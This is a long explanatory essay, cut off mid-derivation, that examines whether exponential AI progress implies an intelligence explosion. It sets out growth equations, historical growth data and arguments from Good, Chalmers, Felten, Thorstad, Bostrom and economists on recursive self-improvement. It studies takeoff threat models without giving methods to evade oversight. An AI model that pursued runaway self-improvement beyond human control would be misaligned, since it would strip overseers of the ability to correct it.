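# Would exponential growth in AI capability produce an intelligence explosion?

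## What exponential growth and an intelligence explosion are

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway improvement in machine intelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones. The British statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. People often describe AI progress as exponential, but exponential growth does not necessarily mean that such an explosion has begun.

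Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows this way. An explosion in the strict mathematical sense requires the percentage rate itself to rise, so exponential growth in AI capability would not produce one on its own. Something would have to raise the growth rate, and the usual candidate is AI that does AI research.

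### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. In a 1959 version of the argument, he wrote that the explosion "will clearly occur" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012).

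In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained why the process would repeat, which Good had left implicit. A machine more intelligent than any human can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans could design. Humans designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

This reasoning implies a sequence of ever better machines, but not how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. If instead every successor is 10% more capable than its designer and takes the same time to build, capability grows at a constant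 percentage rate, which is exponential growth. For growth to be faster than exponential, the percentage gains have to increase or the time between machines has to shrink.

The dispute is over Good's word "unquestionably". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames it as a question of returns, meaning how much an AI system's abilities improve when it uses them to improve itself. The process dies out if returns are low and explodes if they are high enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names two ways Good's conclusion could fail even if machines did all the design work. New ideas might become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or the process might run short of something that better machines don't supply.

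### Growth rates, doubling times and one equation

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a given time. A doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, which for modest rates is about 70 divided by the percentage. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), gives the examples of a bank account growing 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing 3% a year, which doubles in about 23.

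Growth is exponential when these numbers stay constant, so it can be slow, like the bank account, or very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability about every 4.5 months. That is more than a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, but if the 4.5 months never changed, it would still be ordinary exponential growth.

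A short equation covers the slower and faster kinds of growth as well:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, is how strongly current capability affects the speed of further improvement.

With p = 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress, and A rises by the same amount every year. With p between 0 and 1, more capable systems do speed progress up, but less than in proportion. At p = 1/2, for example, quadrupling A only doubles the speed. The curve bends upward, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = 1 the speed rises exactly in proportion to A, the percentage rate is constant, and the growth is exponential. With p above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage rate keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the last. (A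 negative p is also possible. Progress then slows down as capability rises.)

If A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, all four curves below initially grow at 10% a year.

| p | Kind of growth | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Singular | 1.25 | 2.0 | 10 | Infinite |

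The bottom row reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the second 2.5, the third 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 10 years in total. On the exponential curve every doubling takes 6.9 years, so it never reaches infinity.

Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and this equation produces it for any p above 1. If A starts at 1, that date is 1/(k(p − 1)) years away. With k = 0.1, that is 10 years for p = 2 but 100 years for p = 1.1.

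Growth can also be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises forever, but the quantity is finite at every date. The equation above cannot describe this case, because it assumes that the speed of progress is a fixed power of A. A rising growth rate is therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of a singularity.

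After two years the highest and lowest curves in the table differ by about 4%, and few measures of AI capability are good enough to tell them apart. Curves with closer exponents are even harder to distinguish. With p = 1.1, the value after nine years is 2.57, compared with 2.46 for the exponential. After fifty years the values are about 1,000 and about 150, and after a hundred years the p = 1.1 curve is infinite. A short record that fits an exponential well may therefore fit several other curves equally well, including one that ends in a singularity and one that is already slowing down.

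*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how soon an observer could tell steady growth from accelerating growth under favourable conditions. In its model, improvements arrive at random moments. The observer knows in advance the initial pace and exactly how much each improvement would speed up an accelerating process, which a real observer would not. If each improvement doubles capability, and the feedback is as strong as recent estimates suggest, the observer needs about eight improvements to hold the chance of error to 5%, according to an approximate formula. By the ninth, only about 9% of the time originally expected before the singularity remains. If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can decide while most of that time is still left.

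### Three meanings of "explosion"

Even specialists use "exponential" loosely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The definition they gave participants described AI developing more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each round is quicker than the last and brings at least the same percentage gain, the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.

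In the strictest sense, an intelligence explosion is singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues adopt this definition. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call the economic counterpart a "Type II" growth explosion. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses it alongside their "Type I", in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment.

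In a weaker sense, an intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up because of AI's own research, with no growth in the number of human researchers, computing power or any other outside input. The condition on outside inputs matters because their growth can also speed up progress. If a company doubles its computing power every year and its models improve faster and faster, the cause may be the extra computing power, and progress may slow once the spending levels off. The acceleration doesn't have to last forever. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the feedback can change, so growth may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

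The third sense concerns only how much happens how quickly. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A very large gain in a short time does not require a singularity, or even a rising growth rate, as a comparison with the first nuclear reactor illustrates. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in 1942. As Yudkowsky recounts, its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later, after about fourteen doublings. Growth through the "prompt" neutrons alone, which a splitting atom releases at once and not after a delay, would also have been exponential, but the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fourteen doublings would then have taken less than two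 seconds, too little time to shut the reactor down.

Chan and colleagues hold that an explosion in their sense, if driven by software alone, requires self-sustaining acceleration. That requirement seems too strong. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so that a decade's progress would arrive every year. If replacing human researchers with AI brought such a speed-up only once, years of advances would arrive in months without self-sustaining acceleration. Much of the danger would be the same, because society would have a tenth of the time to respond.

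Hardly anyone who uses singular models expects growth to actually become infinite. Chalmers says the laws of physics rule it out. Chan and colleagues write that their model breaks down in the limit because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. In a well-known earlier case from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a p = 2 curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues recalled the forecast a month before that date and noted that the population was still finite.

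Such a model can be useful even if it eventually breaks down. It may describe events well for a while, and near the end of the curve capability grows enormously in a short time. In the worked example, the p = 2 curve is at 10 in year 9 and reaches 1,000 a few days before year 10. If real progress left the curve at that point, capability on this measure would already have risen a hundredfold in under a year. The objection that nothing becomes infinite therefore rules out only infinite capability, and leaves open the harder question of how far capability would climb before the model failed.

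### Recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is an even looser term. Everyone uses it to mean that AI helps improve AI, but people disagree about how much AI must contribute. A note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares how people use the term. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that develops its own successor with full autonomy.

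People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. It began years ago under the broadest definition, which counts programmers using AI tools to build AI. Favaro and Clark, using the narrowest definition, wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet arrived. Clark has since distinguished two versions, both of which Cunningham records. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system autonomously designs its successor. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity gains of AI laboratories compound.

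Full autonomy would not determine the speed of progress, either. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than its AI systems improved, and strong feedback could speed up a laboratory that still employed many people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop the technical use of the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

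### Who expects what

Felten, who calls himself a sceptic about the singularity, argues that exponential growth is common and gives no reason to expect a break with the past. Yudkowsky takes up Good's case for an explosion, arguing that an AI system can use its gains to improve its own thinking in a way humans never could. Chan and colleagues conclude more tentatively, from preliminary evidence, that using AI to do AI research could make progress accelerate radically. Ord thinks a large speed-up is plausible but singular growth is unlikely, because going from one AI system to the next takes some minimum time. Progress would then settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is strengthening but is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics doubted explosive growth more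 than researchers at the leading AI companies did.

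## The case that exponential growth is not enough

Felten made his case in a series of posts on a Princeton University blog in January 2018. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he saw no theoretical reason to expect literally infinite growth. A day later, in *Singularity Skepticism 2* (2018), he discussed what would happen instead.

### From a savings account to a chess program

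After setting aside faster-than-exponential growth, Felten took exponential growth as the obvious alternative and argued that it does not imply an explosion. His example was a savings account that pays 1% interest. The owner never has a "wealth explosion", because $1,000 deposited for a newborn grows to only about $2,000 by the child's seventieth birthday.

Felten also considered a higher growth rate, using Moore's law as the best historical case he knew. Computing power grew by about 60% a year, doubling every 18 months. Over roughly fifty years it doubled 33 times, which is about a ten-billion-fold improvement. Felten agrees that this was "a big deal", but says that it changed society and the economy gradually and left the nature of human existence much as it was.

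Felten argues that people don't value computing power for its own sake. They value things like health, and have to find ways to turn computing power into them. More computing power helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but he thinks each doubling helps less than the one before. Health therefore improves more like the savings account than like Moore's law.

His example from AI was chess. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead should beat the opponent about 64% of the time. From the 1980s to 2018, exponential improvements in hardware and algorithms produced only a nearly linear rise in computers' Elo ratings. However, Elo is a logarithmic scale, and other measures of the same skill can give a different curve.

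### Why the curve would be almost straight

Good had assumed that a more intelligent machine would be a better designer of machines. Felten asked what would happen if design were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its skill as a designer. If I is intelligence, his model is:

dI/dt = k log I

If intelligence rises from 100 to 10,000, its logarithm doubles, from 2 to 4 in base 10, so a designer a hundred times as intelligent makes progress only twice as fast. The percentage growth rate of intelligence falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

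Felten says that intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T. A rough first guess, with k set to 1, is that intelligence is about T after a long time T. The speed of progress is then about log T. Logarithms change so slowly that the speed was close to this value for most of the period, so multiplying it by time gives a better estimate, T log T. Recalculating the speed from this estimate makes little difference, because log(T log T) equals log T plus log log T, and the second term is much smaller than the first when T is large.

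The result, T log T, grows only slightly faster than a straight line. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, it grows 2.2-fold, while a straight line through zero doubles. In the long run it grows more slowly than the curve for any growth exponent above 0, because a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Machines would still design better machines forever, as Good expected, but nothing resembling an explosion would follow.

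Chess offers some support for the model's assumption that skill rises with the logarithm of the resources behind it, but not for its assumption that a designer with a given skill adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. If the designer added a fixed *percentage* instead, the equation would be dI/dt = k I log I. A machine that improved by 10% a year at an intelligence of 100 would improve by 20% a year at 10,000. Growth would be faster than exponential, although intelligence would still be finite at every date. Hardware and algorithms for chess did improve by percentages, so the chess record could fit this equation as well as the model's.

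The model does refute Good's "unquestionably", since that takes only one coherent way for self-improvement to fizzle out. Felten says that nobody can know for sure whether design works this way, but that his study of computational complexity theory, which deals with how much more computers can achieve with more resources, makes such diminishing returns seem "very plausible" to him. He concludes that the burden of proof is on those who expect a singularity, who have to explain why machine design would have the kind of feedback loop that an explosion needs.

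### Thorstad's grounds for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader case for the same conclusion. He grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human average.

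He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish first and then wait longer and longer for the rest. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. Even a small decline in the yield from each unit of research would add up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

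Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he doubts that anyone could make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight. His fourth argument is that physical limits constrain hardware. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them.

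Thorstad's last argument extends Felten's point about chess. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, people applied exponentially more computing power and got linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He asks his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. METR has since published a candidate, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially.

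Physical limits guarantee that growth will slow at some point, but not that it will do so before AI is far more capable than people. Diminishing returns make acceleration harder without ruling it out. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a comment on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. He pointed out that standard models of economic growth predict singular growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and that people can turn output into more AI workers. In that case, the research workforce grows faster than research gets harder. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They were one of five reasons for doubt, and he had found no argument strong enough to overcome them.

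### Thorstad's reply to Bostrom

Thorstad examines two such arguments. He rejects Chalmers's because it relies on one example, Alan Turing's work at the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead. His reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom is more detailed. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the causes of progress into two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

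Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence (I) by one unit. Suppose an AI system does the design work, and its optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets singular growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes dI/dt proportional to I², a growth exponent of 2. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

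Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is that computer systems doubled in capacity about every 18 months under a roughly constant design effort. Each doubling adds more units of capacity than the last, so if effort was constant, each unit must have become easier to add. Thorstad objects that hardware capacity isn't intelligence, as the transistor figures show, and that effort wasn't constant. Economists estimate that the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

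The eighteenfold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years, as Thorstad describes Moore's law, multiplies capacity about three million times over those 43 years. The capacity added each year also rises about three-million-fold, for only eighteen times the effort. So although each doubling took more effort, the effort per unit of added capacity, which is how Bostrom defines recalcitrance, fell enormously. If we correct for the eighteenfold rise but keep Bostrom's assumption that design effort rises in proportion to capacity, the growth exponent drops from 2 to about 1.8, so growth is still singular.

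Thorstad's more serious objection is that if intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity, a trend in capacity is weak evidence of how hard it is to raise intelligence. Bostrom's equation may still be right, but Moore's law isn't evidence for it.

### How much a steep exponential can change

In the same discussion, Sevilla argued that growth could still reach ten times the rate of today's richest economies under weaker assumptions, for example if AI couldn't do some kinds of work. Thorstad answered that Sevilla was confusing *accelerated* growth, where the rate has jumped to a higher level, with *accelerating* growth, where the rate keeps rising. An economy that goes from 2% a year to 20% and stays there is growing exponentially again after the jump, so it doesn't meet Thorstad's definition of a singularity. He kept to that definition in an October 2025 interview for Into AI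 Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he objected to people who now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis without acceleration. He said they are free to do so, but that it is a different claim and needs a different discussion.

Thorstad and Felten are right that exponential growth is neither singular growth nor self-sustaining acceleration. But an explosion can also mean a very large gain in a short time, and whether exponential growth produces one depends on its rate. The three growth rates below are all exponential.

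| Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in ten years | Time to grow ten-billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 10% | 2,300 years |
| 60% | 18 months | 110-fold | 49 years |
| 900% | 3.6 months | Ten-billion-fold | 10 years |

The top row is Felten's savings account, and the middle row is Moore's law. At 900% a year, a quantity grows tenfold annually, and the whole fifty-year improvement in computing would fit into a decade. The savings account shows that exponential growth can be slow enough to be harmless, but not that it must be.

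Thorstad's own examples have the same limitation. He calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. He concludes that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But at 900% a year, a thousandfold gain would take three years.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the discussion of Harris's summary, proposed a definition based only on the size of the growth. He would count more than tenfold growth in the world economy within a decade as a singularity. He called this threshold tame for a singularity prediction but wild by any other standard. Steady growth of 26% a year would meet it.

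Some exponential trends in AI are already very steep. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability halves every 4.5 months. If that continued for ten years, software would become about a hundred million times more efficient. But Felten's point about Moore's law applies here too. Efficiency, like computing power, is an input, and increasing it a hundred-million-fold need not bring a remotely similar gain in what people care about.

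The stronger part of Felten's argument concerns how much each gain in AI achieves once people or machines put it to use, which has little to do with whether growth is exponential. But his comparison with Moore's law leaves out speed. Computing changed the world gradually partly because it took fifty years to improve ten-billion-fold. The same changes in work, communication and warfare would have been much harder to absorb in ten years.

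### Has anything grown faster than exponentially?

Felten's first post gives reasons to doubt a literal singularity, but it does not rule out faster-than-exponential growth, although he says at the start of his second post that he had ruled it out. He notes in the first post that growth can be faster than exponential without producing a singularity. His only argument against this milder kind of growth is his observation that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially over time.

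Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, disputed this in a comment under Felten's post. He wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. World population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then by 0.1% and then by 1%. Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise forever. He asked whether technology has already reached its limits or still leaves room for growth of 10% or even 100% a year. He thought most people would count a large enough rise in the growth rate as a singularity.

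Christiano said that this history fits the simplest economic models in which growth feeds on itself. The economist Michael Kremer built a two-part model of this kind that covers a million years in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

One part of Kremer's model comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, the land can feed more people, and population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level. If land's share of output is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, population in the model grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms.

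The other part concerns inventions. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention takes no more work to make if a billion people use it than if a thousand do, so everyone benefits from every inventor. Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

Each part feeds the other. More people produce better technology, and better technology supports more people. If N is the population, the percentage growth rate is proportional to N itself, which means:

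dN/dt = cN²

The growth exponent here is 2, which produces a singularity. Kremer notes that population would become infinite in finite time if birth rates never fell.

His population figures follow this pattern until the middle of the twentieth century. Each growth rate below is the average up to the next estimate in his series.

| Year | World population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
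|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Between 1500 and 1960, population rose sevenfold and its growth rate eightfold, close to what the model predicts. Across the whole series, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

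Total output shows a similar pattern. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC to fit a growth model that includes random shocks. He estimated a growth exponent of about 1.55, which means each doubling of the world economy raised its growth rate by almost half.

### How good is the historical evidence?

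Much of the data on long-run growth is poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little support for the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does. A single transition would not count as accelerating growth in Thorstad's sense.

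One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be too noisy to use, but still defended continuous acceleration. The commenter argued that the data since 1500 are much better and that a few separate exponentials fit them badly. A model with several exponentials also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better than a single curve even if the single curve is correct. In another comment, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, that growth rates rise in proportion to the economy's size. If they rise as any fixed positive power of its size, output still reaches infinity in a finite time.

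Holden Karnofsky has used the history of economic growth to argue that this century may be the most important one. His best guess in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Felten's generalisation fails on either reading. Even Garfinkel's single transition took centuries, and growth during it was faster than exponential. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad called it "deeply misleading" to say that accelerating growth has been the norm for most of human history, and said that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was wrong according to the historical estimates he knew. The early data are so bad that Thorstad can reasonably doubt that accelerating growth was the norm, but his claim about sustained growth is hard to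 reconcile with the figures since 1500.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The best reply to Christiano is that the pattern of rising growth rates ended. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, and the growth rate of the world economy stopped rising at around the same time. Thorstad uses population as a warning against extrapolation. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection he cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

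Roodman's results show how badly extrapolation can go wrong. His model predicts that world output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047, and puts the chance that this never happens at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That certainty comes only from the form of the equation. Roodman says the prediction conflicts with the laws of physics and is hard to reconcile with two centuries of steady growth in the richest countries. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

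But Roodman finds the steady growth more puzzling than the acceleration. Economists can easily explain why growth would accelerate, because more people and more wealth produce more ideas. They have no equally simple explanation for a constant rate, which the standard models produce only if economists assume that something, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. Roodman therefore can't rule out that the past two centuries are a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

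This weakens the burden-of-proof argument. Felten and Thorstad both treat a rising growth rate as the unusual claim, but it is unusual only compared with the past sixty years, not the past five hundred. Thorstad fairly says that his opponents must do more than show that very fast growth is physically possible or that the evidence fails to exclude it. But anyone who predicts that AI will keep improving at a constant percentage rate also needs a reason to think that AI researchers will not change that rate. In the forum discussion, a commenter called RobertM also asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad.

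The cause of the break matters more than the choice of period. Kremer attributes the break to rising incomes, not to famine or exhausted resources. In the fuller version of his model, population cannot grow fast enough to keep up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. Better technology then no longer makes the population grow faster, which removes one of the two links in the feedback loop.

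Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, discusses models of growth in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the ones he finds most plausible, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so growth stays exponential only if the population grows exponentially. These models can therefore explain why growth has not sped up since about 1880. They also allow faster-than-exponential growth if extra output once again produces extra researchers. Extra output no longer leads people to have more children, but a company might restore the link by spending its revenue on running more AI researchers.

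## The case that AI improving AI would make growth accelerate

People who expect an intelligence explosion can agree with Felten that exponential growth does not imply one. They argue that growth would accelerate if AI systems took over AI research from people, who have done most of it so far. Better AI has not produced more people, but each improvement would then also make the research workforce larger or faster. The growth rate would depend on how good AI already is, unlike the fixed interest rate on Felten's savings account.

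### Faster researchers

The simplest version of the argument is about speed. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total time approaches four years as the doublings continue, so in this model speed becomes infinite four years after the AI systems take over.

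Yudkowsky published this series in 1996, although Chalmers notes that he later stopped endorsing arguments from hardware trends. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a fuller version. In it, the price of computing power halves every four years if the number of computer scientists stays the same. If an equally large population of artificial computer scientists joins them, the price halves every two years. Cheaper computing power then buys more artificial computer scientists:

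dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial computer scientists, and a is a constant. By the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing power is cheaper. By the second, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. Combining them gives:

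dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

If c stayed at 1, computing power would get cheaper exponentially, as it did with human researchers. But c grows, and once it is large, its speed of growth is roughly proportional to c². This is a growth exponent of 2, as in Kremer's model of population, so c becomes infinite in a finite time.

The date depends surprisingly little on the budget. Solomonoff calculated that if a year's spending, at the starting price, would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, c would become infinite in 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and at a hundredth 21.5 years. He thought a hundredfold gain within the 11 years was very likely, but he did not expect a literal infinity, which in science usually means that the equations are breaking down.

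Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same amount of work. That is too optimistic, since keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the roboticist Hans Moravec found a weaker condition that would still produce a singularity.

Suppose the researchers run on the newest computers, each generation takes the same amount of work to design, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The design times are then 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never passes about 1.65 times the first, so speed still becomes infinite in a finite time. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, and growth is only exponential. Speeding up the researchers therefore turns linear growth into exponential growth,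 and exponential growth into growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

### Better designers

Chalmers calls this process a "speed explosion". In Good's intelligence explosion, machines become better thinkers, not just faster ones, and either explosion could happen without the other.

Chalmers's argument for Good's version depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, the gains in Good's sequence of ever better machines need not dwindle. Chalmers thinks they might even increase, because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

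Thorstad objects that Turing worked when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

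These objections remove most of the evidence for the thesis, but they don't show that it is false. Chalmers's argument also doesn't need the thesis to hold forever or for every kind of machine. He suggests that a hundred steps might be enough, and a hundred gains of 10% would multiply intelligence almost 14,000-fold. His argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence either. It works with any ability, perhaps programming, that makes systems with more of it better at creating systems with still more of it.

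But even if the proportionality thesis is true, equal percentage gains at equal intervals produce only exponential growth. Chalmers gets faster growth by adding the speed explosion. If each machine needs two years of its own working time to create a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years. Whether generations would come faster depends on how much research each one takes, which the thesis does not cover.

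### A model in which ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that does cover it. Most recent work on AI improving AI starts from his equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means the efficiency of software, or how much useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labour.
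- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers are only 41% faster.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were 0, a research team of constant size would improve technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the team's percentage gain halves each time technology doubles.

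With a constant number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β. Since β is positive, the exponent is below 1 and percentage growth slows, as in Thorstad's fishing pond.

To see how much research effort steady growth needs, divide both sides of the equation by A. The percentage growth rate is then δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. That happens when technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour. This ratio is the returns to research:

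r = λ/β

More generally, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (When effort grows exponentially, yearly and cumulative effort double at the same pace.) If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles, while if r is 0.5, effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The size of the workforce depends on how much computing power is available to run them, C, and on how much research each unit of computing power produces, A. In suitable units:

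L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now speeds up further progress by enlarging the workforce, to a degree that depends on λ, but it also slows progress by using up easy improvements, to a degree that depends on β. If computing power is constant, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1.

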